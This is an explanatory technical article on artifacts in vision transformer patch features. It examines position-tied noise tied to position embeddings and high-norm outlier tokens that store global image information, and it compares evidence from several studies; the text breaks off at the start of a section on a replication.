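# Position-Tied Noise and High-Norm Outlier Tokens in Vision Transformers

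## What are patch features, and what counts as an artifact in them?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. For each patch, it computes a patch feature, which is a vector of several hundred numbers that encode what the patch shows and how it relates to the rest of the scene. Programs that outline objects, estimate depth or match parts between photographs take these vectors as input, often without further training of the network. The vectors, arranged in the same order as the patches, form a coarse map of the image. Ideally, the map changes where the image changes. In many widely used models, it also contains patterns that don't correspond to anything in the image, which researchers call artifacts.

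### From pixels to dense features

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) described the architecture that later models have mostly kept. The network cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$, with $C$ colour channels, into $N = HW/P^2$ patches of $P \times P$ pixels. With $P = 16$, a 224 × 224 image gives a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. A linear projection turns each patch's $P^2C$ pixel values into a vector of fixed length $D$, called the patch token, which the network then modifies layer by layer. The network also adds a [CLS] token (short for "class") at the front of the sequence. This vector starts from a learned value, belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image.

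The layers that follow have no built-in knowledge of which patch lies next to which. The usual way to supply it is a position embedding: one learned vector per grid position, which the network adds to the patch token at the input. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, write the forward pass so that this vector stands as a separate term. For patch $i$ the input is

$$\mathbf{z}_0^i = \mathbf{x}_p^i\mathbf{E} + \mathbf{E}_{pos}^i$$

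and each layer $\ell = 1, \dots, L$ then makes two updates to the whole sequence of tokens, before a final normalisation:

$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}$$

$$\mathbf{z}_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell$$

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_L)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_p^i$ holds the pixel values of patch $i$, $\mathbf{E}$ is the projection matrix with $P^2C$ rows and $D$ columns, $\mathbf{E}_{pos}^i$ is the position embedding of patch $i$, and $\mathbf{z}_\ell$ is the set of all token vectors after layer $\ell$. The [CLS] token has a position embedding too.

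Layer normalisation (LayerNorm, or LN) subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides the result by the entries' standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only step in which tokens exchange information. Learned linear maps produce a query, a key and a value from each token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the second token's value goes into the first token's update. For a single head, the result in matrix form is $\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{K}^\top/\sqrt{d})\,\mathbf{V}$, where $d$ is the length of a query or key and the softmax makes the weights in each row sum to one. MSA runs several heads in parallel.

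MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them, and it acts on each token separately.

Both updates add to the token and replace nothing. Writing $\mathbf{a}_\ell^i$ and $\mathbf{m}_\ell^i$ for what the attention block and the MLP block of layer $\ell$ contribute to patch $i$, one can unroll the equations into a single sum:

$$\mathbf{z}_L^i = \mathbf{x}_p^i\mathbf{E} + \mathbf{E}_{pos}^i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\mathbf{a}_\ell^i + \mathbf{m}_\ell^i\right)$$

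This running sum is the residual stream, and it can have two different defects. The term $\mathbf{E}_{pos}^i$ is the same for every image and stays in the sum unless a block learns to cancel it. A block can also write a very large vector into one token, and that vector stays until something cancels it.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues built the network for classification and used only the [CLS] row of the output $\mathbf{y}$. The other $N$ rows, taken together as a map, are the dense features.

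Model names give the size of the network and often the patch size, so ViT-B/16 is the "Base" model with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Base has 12 layers, $D = 768$ and 86 million parameters. Large has 24 layers, $D = 1024$ and 307 million parameters. The "giant" model, which appears often below, has 40 layers, $D = 1536$ and 1.1 billion parameters. When an image has a higher resolution than the training images, the grid has more patches, and users interpolate the position embeddings to fit it.

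### The models that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a few pretrained networks. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) introduced its successor in *DINOv2*. They trained the giant model on 142 million images, then distilled it by training smaller versions to reproduce its outputs. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) added register tokens, which are extra learned inputs tied to no patch. The version of DINOv2 with registers is called DINOv2-reg. The models differ in their training objective and, as Yang and colleagues point out, in how they encode position.

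| Model | Training objective | Position embedding |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | Agreement between a "student" and a "teacher" network on different crops of one image, without labels | Learned, added at the input |
| DINOv2 | The DINO objective, plus prediction of the teacher's output for masked patches | Learned, added at the input |
| DINOv2-reg | As DINOv2, with register tokens | Learned, added at the input |
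| DeiT-III | Prediction of image class labels | Learned, added at the input |
| CLIP and its open-source counterpart OpenCLIP | Matching of images with their captions | Learned, added at the input |
| MAE | Reconstruction of the pixels of hidden patches | Fixed sine waves, added at the input |
| EVA-02 | Reproduction of a CLIP model's patch features from a partly masked image | Rotation inside attention |

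The identifier of the checkpoint that Yang and colleagues call CLIP suggests that it was trained on LAION-2B, the image–text collection used for OpenCLIP models, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Its results may therefore not carry over to the original CLIP.

### How researchers score the features

The most common test is the linear probe. Researchers freeze the network, train a single linear layer on its output, and use that layer's accuracy to measure what the features contain. For segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as "road" or "dog", the layer predicts the classes from the patch tokens. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). To compute it, they divide the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region by the number in either, for each class, and then average over classes. For depth estimation, a similar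 probe predicts the distance at each pixel.

Image classification accuracy is a poor measure of patch token quality. When Oquab and colleagues removed the masked-patch objective from a trial version of DINOv2, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 85.8% to 85.3%, while segmentation on ADE20k, a dataset of everyday scenes, fell from 47.1 to 44.2 mIoU.

Unsupervised object discovery is a harsher test, because it involves no training on top of the features at all. The method in most of the papers is LOST, from Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*. It rests on the assumptions that patches of one object resemble each other more than they resemble the background, and that the object covers less area than the background. LOST then works as follows:

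1. Take one vector $\mathbf{f}_p$ per patch, by default its key in the last attention layer, and link two patches $p$ and $q$ if $\mathbf{f}_p^\top\mathbf{f}_q \geq 0$.
2. Choose as seed the patch with the fewest links.
3. Among the patches with the fewest links (typically 100 of them), add to the seed those that have a non-negative dot product with it.
4. Mark every patch whose dot products with the seed set sum to zero or more, keep the connected region that contains the original seed, and draw a box around it.

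The box counts as correct if its intersection over union with a human-labelled box exceeds 0.5. CorLoc is the percentage of boxes that are correct.

On PASCAL VOC 2007, Siméoni and colleagues reached a CorLoc of 61.9 by running LOST on the keys of a small DINO model. Darcet and colleagues ran it on the keys of a much larger DINOv2 model and got 35.3. The ranking reverses in segmentation: for base-size models on ADE20k, Yang and colleagues measured 47.3 mIoU for DINOv2 and 31.0 for DINO. This mismatch prompted Darcet and colleagues to look for artifacts. A plausible reason is that a linear probe can learn to give no weight to a disruptive direction in the features, whereas every direction contributes to the raw dot products that LOST uses. A background patch with an odd vector may therefore have very few links and become the seed.

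CorLoc scores from different papers may not be directly comparable because the papers use different features to find objects. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on keys for DINOv2 but on values for DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, while Yang and colleagues used the norms of the output vectors to indicate objects.

### Three ways to look at a feature map

A patch feature has 768 numbers, too many to view directly, so every picture of dense features discards most of the information. Papers use three kinds of picture, and each discards different information.

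A **principal-component map** shows the dense features as colours. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Oquab and colleagues compute the first three directions over the patches of a few related images and show each patch's coordinates along them as three colour channels, so patches with similar features get similar colours. Yang and colleagues found grid-like patterns across whole feature maps using this view. The map covers only three directions out of hundreds, so a defect that accounts for little of the variance may not appear. It is also a poor guide to vector length. Darcet and colleagues plot only the first component and end their colour scale at three standard deviations, so a vector just beyond that range looks the same as one far beyond it.

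A **norm map** plots the length $\lVert\mathbf{z}_L^i\rVert_2$ of each output patch token, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The length has to be measured before the final LayerNorm, which makes all vectors roughly equal in length. In DINOv2-giant, Darcet and colleagues found that most norms were between 0 and 100, but 2.37% of tokens had norms above 150. These tokens appear as isolated bright spots in the map. A norm map doesn't show direction, so two tokens that point opposite ways can look identical in it.

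Whether DINOv2-base appears to have artifacts depends on how its features are examined. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, examined its norm map, found a narrow and symmetric spread of lengths, and described its artifacts as negligible. Yang and colleagues coloured its features by principal components and found clear artifacts that stay in the same positions across images. The findings are compatible because the pattern is in the directions of the vectors, while their lengths are unremarkable.

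An **attention map** plots the weight that the [CLS] token gives to each patch in the last attention layer, usually averaged over heads:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_{\mathrm{cls},j}^\top\mathbf{k}_{i,j}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

with $h$ the number of heads. Caron and colleagues made this view popular by showing that DINO's attention maps trace the outlines of objects. An artifact appears in it as a background patch with a very large weight, and because the weights sum to one, such a patch leaves the rest of the image dark. But the map involves only the query of one token and the keys of the others. A disturbance that has little effect on those dot products leaves no trace in it, however badly it distorts the patch tokens themselves.

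### High attention and high norm

Darcet and colleagues equated artifacts, in both attention maps and features, with high-norm outlier tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues argue that this holds for DINOv2-giant, where the attention map and norm map look nearly the same, but not in general. For DINOv2-large, they show images where one patch dominates the attention map but does not stand out comparably in the norm map. They call such a patch a high-attention token and reserve "high-norm" for tokens that stand out in the norm map. They also call the norm map a "feature map", a term that other papers use for the dense features or a colour picture of them.

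The terms should be kept apart because attention weights and the norm map are computed from different quantities. Attention weights in the last layer come from queries and keys, which the network computes from $\mathbf{z}_{L-1}$ after a LayerNorm has removed most differences in length. The norm map shows the lengths of the tokens in $\mathbf{z}_L$. Baxevanakis and colleagues also plotted the lengths of the keys and found that, in DINOv2-small, most tokens with unusually long keys had ordinary lengths at the output. A long key can produce a large dot product with the [CLS] query, so such a token could receive a lot of attention without being an outlier in the norm map.

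The case is weaker as evidence about DINOv2-large than as a point about terminology, because it rests on four example images and the same paper's appendix reports that a very small number of high-norm tokens do survive in the model's output. Darcet and colleagues published norm maps for a DINOv2-large model and reported that its artifact patches and norm outliers coincide. The two groups probably looked at different networks, since Darcet and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet-22k, while the public DINOv2-large was distilled from the giant model. Still, diagnosing a high-norm token requires measuring its norm, because a bright spot in an attention map is not enough evidence.

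### Two families of artifact

Position-tied noise is the part of the patch features that depends on a patch's position in the grid rather than on the image content. It covers the whole feature map, and Yang and colleagues trace it to the position embeddings, partly because a similar pattern appears when the input is all zeros. High-norm outlier tokens are a small number of tokens whose vectors are much longer than the rest, by about ten times in DINOv2-giant. Darcet and colleagues attribute them to the network using uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

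Register tokens are the standard remedy for high-norm outliers. They give the model somewhere else to store the information those outliers hold, but they leave the term $\mathbf{E}_{pos}^i$ in the input unchanged. A model with registers may therefore still have position-tied noise, and much of the practical advice about cleaning dense features depends on whether it does.

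## Where does position-tied noise come from?

Yang and colleagues attribute the noise to the position embeddings. This is plausible because, in most of the models they studied, the embeddings are the only part of a patch's input that stays the same from image to image. Any part of the output that doesn't depend on the image must therefore come from the position embeddings, the network's weights, or the two together. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports part of their account but shows that the weights, and hence the training, matter more than they suggest.

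### Three observations on DINOv2

In the zero-input test, Yang and colleagues fed a pretrained DINOv2 a tensor of zeros instead of an image. Setting $\mathbf{x}_p^i = 0$ in the input equation leaves $\mathbf{z}_0^i = \mathbf{E}_{pos}^i$, so the layers receive only position embeddings. (Implementations may also add the same constant bias to every patch.) The output was mostly the kind of noise that the model produces on photographs. They then compared zero-input maps with maps of a cat photograph for all 12 layers of several base-size models, and saw related artifacts in almost every layer.

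They also compared the standard DINOv2 with a version trained without position embeddings, whose feature maps did not show the pattern. In a video, the pattern stayed in roughly the same place in the frame while the scene changed.

The zero-input test shows that the network can produce the pattern from position alone, but not how large the pattern is when the token also carries an image. A tensor of zeros is unlike any training image. If it enters after the usual colour normalisation, it is equivalent to a uniform image in the average colour. LayerNorm makes this worse because it rescales every token, and the position embedding, normally only one part of the token, is now all of it.

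Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) closed part of this gap in *INSID3*. They worked mainly with DINOv3, the 2025 successor to DINOv2, and used random noise as the meaningless input. They found the main directions along which the resulting features varied and removed those directions from the features of real photographs. They then tested the features on SPair-71k, a benchmark for matching points on two objects of the same category. At the middle of three tolerances, the share of correct matches rose from 45.0% to 50.0% with DINOv3, but only from 50.5% to 50.8% with DINOv2. The patterns DINOv3 produces from meaningless input therefore also disturb its features for real photographs. However, the method removes 500 directions by default, far more than a pair of coordinates needs, and some of these may have little to do with position.

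A DINOv2 without position embeddings cannot produce a pattern tied to the grid, because swapping two patches only swaps their outputs. The comparison with this model could therefore hardly have shown position-tied noise. It is still useful, because artifacts with some other cause could have remained and apparently did not.

Of the three observations, only the video involves an unmodified network and ordinary images. It is good evidence that the pattern is fixed in place, but it can't show why.

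### Splitting the output into three terms

On this basis Yang and colleagues write the output of a ViT as a sum:

$$\mathbf{y} \approx f(\mathbf{x}) + g(p) + h(\mathbf{x}, p)$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the map of output tokens, $\mathbf{x}$ is the image and $p$ is the position in the grid. The semantic term $f$ depends only on what the image shows, and the artifact term $g$ depends only on the grid position. Because $g$ is the same for every image, it is position-tied noise in the strict sense. The residual $h$ depends on both image content and position. If the pattern were stronger on a blank wall than on a patch of grass, the difference would be part of $h$.

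The formula is an approximation, and it does not determine the terms uniquely, because adding a constant vector to $f$ and subtracting it from $g$ leaves the sum unchanged. To get values, Yang and colleagues fit the terms to hundreds of crops of each image, on the principle that $f$ moves with the content while $g$ stays fixed to the grid.

The split also depends on the assumption that an object's features should not change when the object moves within the frame, which makes any dependence on position a defect. Other researchers disagree, and whether $g$ is noise depends on the task. According to *ElasticDino* (2026), removing positional information entirely severely damages a model's ability to capture how objects in an image relate in space. Cuttano and colleagues give the example of sky, which is easier to recognise if the features also encode how high up a patch is.

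A related split needs no fitting. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers*, define it through averages:

$$\mathbf{z}_\ell^i(\mathbf{x}) = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_{pos}^i + \boldsymbol{\mu}_{con}^i(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean of all patch tokens at layer $\ell$, over all images and positions. The positional part $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{pos}^i$ is the mean at position $i$ over all images, minus $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. The content part $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{con}^i(\mathbf{x})$ is the remainder. This sum is exact and its terms are unique. The positional part corresponds to $g$, while the content part contains both $f$ and $h$. However, Doshi and colleagues average over 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and photographs tend to have sky at the top and ground at the bottom, so some of $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{pos}^i$ is ordinary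 content that is common at that position.

### Measuring the correlation with position

To put a number on the dependence, Yang and colleagues used the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which measures how closely two scalar variables are associated, whether or not the relation is linear. One draws a scatter plot of the two variables, lays a grid of $|X|$ columns and $|Y|$ rows over it, and computes the mutual information $I$ between column and row, that is, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. MIC is the highest normalised value over all grids with fewer than $B$ cells:

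$$\mathrm{MIC}(X;Y) = \max_{|X||Y|<B} \frac{I[X;Y]}{\log_2 \min(|X|,|Y|)}$$

The MIC runs from 0 for unrelated variables to 1 for a perfect functional relation. A patch feature has hundreds of channels (entries), so the score is the average of the highest MIC between any channel and the horizontal coordinate and the highest MIC between any channel and the vertical coordinate. The results come from 100 random ImageNet images.

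| Part of the output | DINOv2 | DeiT-III | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Artifact term $g$ | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Semantic term $f$ | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

In all three models the semantic term follows position less than the raw features do, as the hypothesis predicts.

However, the table is weak evidence about the cause. The fitting procedure assigns to $g$ whatever stays with the grid and to $f$ whatever moves with the content, so a high value for $g$ and a low value for $f$ partly confirm that the fit worked. The values for CLIP are all low. For DeiT-III, the artifact term scores slightly below the raw features, although the paper's appendix describes that term as the most position-dependent of the three.

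Taking the best of several hundred channels raises the score even for unrelated data, and the table gives no chance level for comparison. Common layouts, such as sky above ground, also raise it. However, the score can miss a pattern that depends on row and column jointly. A checkerboard, for example, has equal numbers of dark and light cells in every row and every column, so neither coordinate alone predicts the colour. Yang and colleagues call the numbers empirical indicators because no ground truth is available for these patterns.

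### The pattern changes with depth

In the shallow layers of DINOv2, Yang and colleagues found that position-tied noise forms mostly low-frequency patterns, which vary slowly from patch to patch. In the deeper layers they found high-frequency patterns, with abrupt changes between neighbouring patches that make the feature map look like a grid. The same progression appeared in models from ViT-small to ViT-large. DINO and MAE are exceptions, as their artifacts are faint and the artifact term fitted to their features is typically low-frequency.

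The pattern changes with depth, so the attention and MLP blocks must transform the position signal or write new position-dependent vectors. If the residual stream only carried the input embedding forward unchanged, the pattern would look much the same at every depth. The position information comes from the position embedding, and the trained weights determine the pattern it produces.

Other measurements show that fine positional detail fades with depth. Doshi and colleagues trained linear probes to identify a patch's exact grid position from its token. In the early layers of both DINOv2-base and a ViT-base trained on class labels, the probes were almost always right. Accuracy stayed higher in DINOv2 than in the ViT through the middle layers, but fell to about 20% in the deepest layers of both models. This is still far above chance, which is below 1% for grids of 196 or 256 patches.

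The two models differ more in the geometry of the positional part. Doshi and colleagues found that in DINOv2 the vectors $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{pos}^i$ form a sheet that keeps the layout of the grid at every layer, while in the supervised model the sheet collapses almost to a line by layer 5. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that positional information in DINOv2-base shrinks towards a roughly two-dimensional subspace in the later layers.

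A smooth two-dimensional sheet is hard to reconcile with a high-frequency grid pattern in the same layers. The choice of checkpoint may explain some of the conflict, because both of these studies used DINOv2 with registers, whereas the layer-by-layer maps of Yang and colleagues show DINOv2 without them. It's also possible that the sheet accounts for most of the positional variance and the grid pattern for a small remainder that is still easy to see in pictures.

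### Fixed, learned and rotary embeddings

If adding a position embedding to the token causes the noise, a different way of encoding position might avoid it. The models that Yang and colleagues examined cover three types. MAE adds fixed sine waves, DINOv2 adds learned vectors, and EVA-02 uses a rotary embedding, which adds nothing to the token. Inside each attention block, a rotary embedding rotates pairs of entries in the queries and keys by angles proportional to the patch's position. If $\mathbf{R}_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, then

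$$(\mathbf{R}_m\mathbf{q})^\top(\mathbf{R}_n\mathbf{k}) = \mathbf{q}^\top\mathbf{R}_{n-m}\mathbf{k}$$

so the attention score depends on the offset between two patches and not on where the pair lies.

Yang and colleagues found artifacts with all three types of embedding, to varying extents. The EVA-02 result has a serious confound, because the model was trained to reproduce CLIP features that already had artifacts. Its noise resembles CLIP's, especially in the later layers, so it may have acquired the pattern from CLIP. The three models also differ in training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the embedding. Artifacts are barely visible in DINO but obvious in DINOv2, although both add learned vectors.

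DINOv3 is a better test because it has a rotary embedding and did not learn from CLIP's patch features. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) measured how well a linear model can predict a patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates from its output features. They used 100 electron-microscope images of materials such as powders and fibres, which look alike all over, so the image content does not reveal a patch's position. For each image they fitted the model to about 2.5% of the patches and computed $R^2$ on the others. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average coordinate, and a negative value means worse than that. They repeated the procedure on images of pure random noise.

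The table sets their scores beside the visual impressions of Yang and colleagues, who did not examine the last three models.

| Model | Position embedding | Visible artifacts | $R^2$, micrographs | $R^2$, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-base | Learned, added | Very few | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2-base | Learned, added | Clear | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| MAE-base | Fixed sine waves, added | Very few | 0.79 | 0.70 |
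| DeiT-base (artifacts: DeiT-III) | Learned, added | Noticeable | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| CLIP-base | Learned, added | Noticeable | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| EVA-02-base | Rotary | Clear | 0.09 | −0.10 |
| DINOv3-small+ | Rotary | – | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| ViT-base, trained on class labels | Learned, added | – | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| SAM (image segmentation model) | Learned, added | – | 0.77 | 0.91 |

One rotary model has the highest score, and another has one of the lowest. Scores vary just as widely among models that add learned position vectors. The type of position embedding therefore predicts little about a model's score, and position-dependent features don't require an additive term in the residual stream.

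The table also shows that visual inspection and the linear model's scores disagree. MAE and DINO look clean but score high, while CLIP and EVA-02 look noisy and score near zero. This is likely because the two methods respond to different patterns. Coordinates increase steadily across the image, so a linear model picks up smooth ramps, which are easy to miss in a colour picture. An abrupt grid pattern is easy to see but may do little to help predict a coordinate.

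Position can also be present in the features when the score is low. For images of 600 to 800 pixels, 2.5% of the patches is well under a hundred, fewer than the number of entries in a feature vector. With so few examples, the fit succeeds only where position is prominent in the features. That would explain why Pawlowsky and colleagues got only 0.07 for a ViT trained on class labels, while Doshi and colleagues could identify the exact patch about a fifth of the time in the deepest layers of such a model.

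To test whether the positional component carries over between images, Pawlowsky and colleagues fitted the linear model to one micrograph and applied it to other images without refitting. For DINOv2-small, $R^2$ fell from 0.80 on the original micrograph to 0.59 on another micrograph and 0.49 on a photograph of an everyday texture. Much of the signal is therefore shared between images, like $g$, and the drop is consistent with some of it depending on content, like $h$. Some output channels are close to pure ramps regardless of what the image shows.

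Rotary embeddings encode only the offsets between tokens, but an attention layer that uses them can still learn to express absolute position. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer to output the coordinates of each cell in a fixed 32 × 32 array of random values. The layer succeeded with fixed, learned and rotary embeddings. It failed without any embedding and with ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. They suspect that rotary embeddings work because their slowest rotations turn gradually enough to act as a long-range signal across the whole grid. The experiment does not show that DINOv3 expresses position in this way.

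The way positional information changes with depth suggests that rotary embeddings may have a similar effect. A learned embedding is added once, at the input, whereas a rotary embedding acts in every attention block. Pawlowsky and colleagues found that individual channels become less positional towards the output in DINOv2, which uses a learned embedding, and more positional in DINOv3, which uses a rotary one. *AutoRASOR* (2026), which describes an automatic operator for electron microscopes, reports a similar result for DINOv3. Averaged over 45 micrographs, patches near the edge of the image resembled an edge patch more strongly in later layers than in earlier ones, as did patches near the centre when compared with the central patch.

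### What position embeddings leave unexplained

The cleanest causal evidence comes from a fine-tuning experiment by Pawlowsky and colleagues. They removed the position embedding from a trained DINOv2 and trained the model to reproduce its original features with the four most positional channels set to zero. They repeated this with ALiBi, with fixed sine waves, and with no position embedding. The positional gradients returned with sine waves but mostly did not with ALiBi, where $R^2$ on micrographs fell from 0.86 to −0.06. Because the starting weights, images and targets were the same each time, this difference comes from the encoding. The result may not extend to ALiBi in general, because this variant joins opposite edges of the image, which removes any border that could mark a position. The sine-wave result is also supported only by pictures of the features, not by scores.

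The encoding seems to set what positional information a network can express, while training determines how much of it reaches the output. In the table above, the models trained without labels or captions (DINO, DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE) all score at least 0.71 on micrographs, while those trained on labels, captions or CLIP features score at most 0.21. SAM does not fit this split, because its developers started from an MAE model and then trained it further with supervision. Segmentation also requires knowing where things are, so Pawlowsky and colleagues could not say whether the earlier training or the segmentation task accounts for SAM's score of 0.77.

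Training a network to predict hidden patches can't be the only source of position-tied noise, because the original DINO has no such objective and still scores 0.71. It may contribute in MAE and DINOv2, which do have this objective, by forcing the network to keep track of position. For DINOv3, Cuttano and colleagues suspect Gram anchoring, a training term that keeps the similarities among an image's patch features stable during training and could strengthen spatial correlations as a side effect. They did not test this by training a model without it, and they say the rotary embedding may also contribute.

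Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object more directly in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, arguing that position embeddings alone cannot fully account for the artifacts. They averaged the features of OpenAI's CLIP over shifted and mirrored copies of each image, which suppresses anything that does not move with the content. They then trained a copy of the network, with most of its weights frozen, to match the averaged features. Adding even one register token brought a large improvement. Allowing the position embeddings to change also helped, but the benefit shrank as they added more registers, up to 16.

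This evidence is suggestive at best. The experiment measures how much of the damage adjusting the embeddings can repair, not how much the embeddings caused. Frozen layers that turn a position signal into a grid pattern may still do so after the signal changes a little, and registers could compensate for a fault that began elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues make a second, stronger argument from the uneven results of Yang and colleagues' method, which assumes that artifacts stay in place. On the segmentation benchmark PASCAL VOC 2012, the method raised DINOv2 from 84.13 to 85.43 mIoU and OpenAI's CLIP from 73.88 to 74.74. It slightly lowered the scores of two other CLIP-type models, OpenCLIP (from 71.31 to 71.03) and DFN-CLIP (from 71.98 to 70.47). Chen and colleagues conclude that the assumption of a fixed pattern holds for DINOv2 but not for CLIP. CLIP's low position scores, 0.11 by MIC and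 0.12 by linear prediction, support this conclusion, although the groups used different checkpoints. The case for a positional origin is good in DINOv2, but a large share of the visible artifacts in CLIP-type models probably has another cause.

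## What are high-norm outlier tokens, and what do they store?

High-norm outlier tokens are a separate defect from position-tied noise. Darcet and colleagues gave the first full description of them and concluded that the network discards the content of uninformative patches and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image. A replication by Baxevanakis and colleagues supports this account for DINOv2-giant and parts of it for smaller models. It is less certain whether the network needs the stored information.

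### Size, frequency and onset

The output token norms of DINOv2-giant form two groups, which Darcet and colleagues separated with a hand-picked cutoff of 150. In this model, 2.37% of tokens are above the cutoff. A 224 × 224 image is split into 256 patches, so an average image of that size would have about six outliers.

In DINOv2-giant, outliers separate from the other tokens around layer 15 of 40 and appear only after the first third of training. According to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), the norms rise in the MLP blocks, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active on outlier patches. Darcet and colleagues examined six sizes of DINOv2, from Tiny to giant, and found outliers only in Large, Huge and giant.

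This size threshold holds for DINOv2 but not for models trained in other ways. Baxevanakis and colleagues found outliers in OpenCLIP-base and DeiT-III-small, with higher norms in OpenCLIP-base than in the much larger OpenCLIP-huge. They present this as a correction to the claim that outliers come with models of more than 300 million parameters, although Darcet and colleagues had already reported outliers in Base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models. The two groups agree that DINOv2-small and DINOv2-base have none.

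Nobody has worked out which part of training produces outliers. Darcet and colleagues found none in MAE-large, and suggest that its objective doesn't encourage the network to gather global information, because MAE only has to reconstruct the pixels of individual patches. The original DINO has no outliers either, although its objective concerns the whole image. However, the DINO model they tested was Base size, and DINOv2 has no outliers at that size, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from that of model size.

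### Outliers sit on redundant patches

To find out where outliers occur, Darcet and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each patch's vector and those of its four neighbours, immediately after the patch embedding layer. Patches whose output token had a norm above 150 were much more similar to their neighbours than other patches were. These outlier patches typically show uniform background, such as sky or a wall, and add little to what their neighbours show. The similarity was measured at the input, so the outliers' unusual output vectors can't have caused it.

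Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the test on 5,000 ImageNet images. In DINOv2-giant, outlier patches were about 2.5 times as likely as normal ones to lie in such low-information areas. OpenCLIP-base and DeiT-III-medium gave similar results.

A clear sky contains dozens of redundant patches, so redundancy doesn't determine which patch becomes an outlier. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested whether the same patches remain outliers in three CLIP models when the crop shifts slightly. It took two crops from each image, the second one patch lower and one patch further to the right. The crops contain exactly the same patches except for a strip at the edges, but the outliers often appeared on different ones.

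To measure this, Ro and colleagues computed how far, on average, the [CLS] token's attention would have to move to turn one crop's attention map into the other's. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the distance was 5.4 patches for attention to outliers and 2.5 for attention to other tokens. In CLIP ViT-L/14, it was 4.4 and 1.3. Part of the difference is probably because there are few outliers, so a change in one moves a large share of the attention. But the norm maps show that the outliers change place too. The shift alters both the position embedding of every patch and some of the patch's surroundings, so the experiment can't show which change moves the outliers.

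### What one token reveals

Two of the linear-model tests that Darcet and colleagues ran on outlier tokens measured how much local information they contain. In the first, a model predicted a patch's position in the grid from its output token. It was right for 41.7% of normal tokens and 22.8% of outliers, and its predictions were off by an average of 0.79 patches for normal tokens and 5.09 for outliers. In the second, a model reconstructed the patch's pixels from the token, with an error of 18.38 for normal tokens and 25.23 for outliers. The difference in reconstruction error is more significant than its size suggests, because outliers tend to appear in uniform patches, which should be the easiest to reconstruct since a token could do well by keeping only the patch's average colour.

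However, the tests do not show that outliers have lost the local information, because outliers might encode it differently from normal tokens. The descriptions suggest that both this study and the replication trained one model on all tokens, then scored normal tokens and outliers separately. Only about one token in forty is an outlier, so such a model mostly learns how normal tokens encode position and colour.

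The third test was for global information. Darcet and colleagues picked one token at random from each image, either a normal token or an outlier, and trained a logistic regression classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on six of their fourteen datasets, with the [CLS] token for comparison.

| Dataset | Normal token | Outlier token | [CLS] token |
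|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (aircraft models) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Cars (car models) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| SUN (scenes) | 37.7 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 73.2 | 97.6 | 96.9 |
| Places205 (scenes) | 53.1 | 55.1 | 66.4 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

The Aircraft result is the clearest because a patch of empty sky can't show which model of aircraft is in the picture. If the aircraft model can be identified from that patch's token, the information must have come from other patches through attention. On several datasets, an outlier token is about as good as the [CLS] token, which is trained specifically to represent the whole image.

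The advantage of outliers nearly disappears on Places205 and ImageNet, which have by far the most training images in the table. With enough examples, a classifier may learn to use the weaker global signal in normal tokens, which also receive information from the whole image through attention. If so, outliers differ from normal tokens partly in how easily a classifier can extract global information from them, and not only in how much they contain.

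Darcet and colleagues inferred from these results that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant tokens and use them to store, process and retrieve global information. The tests support the claim that these tokens store global information, but they don't show whether the network retrieves it, because a classifier can find information in a token even if the network never uses that information.

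### The replication

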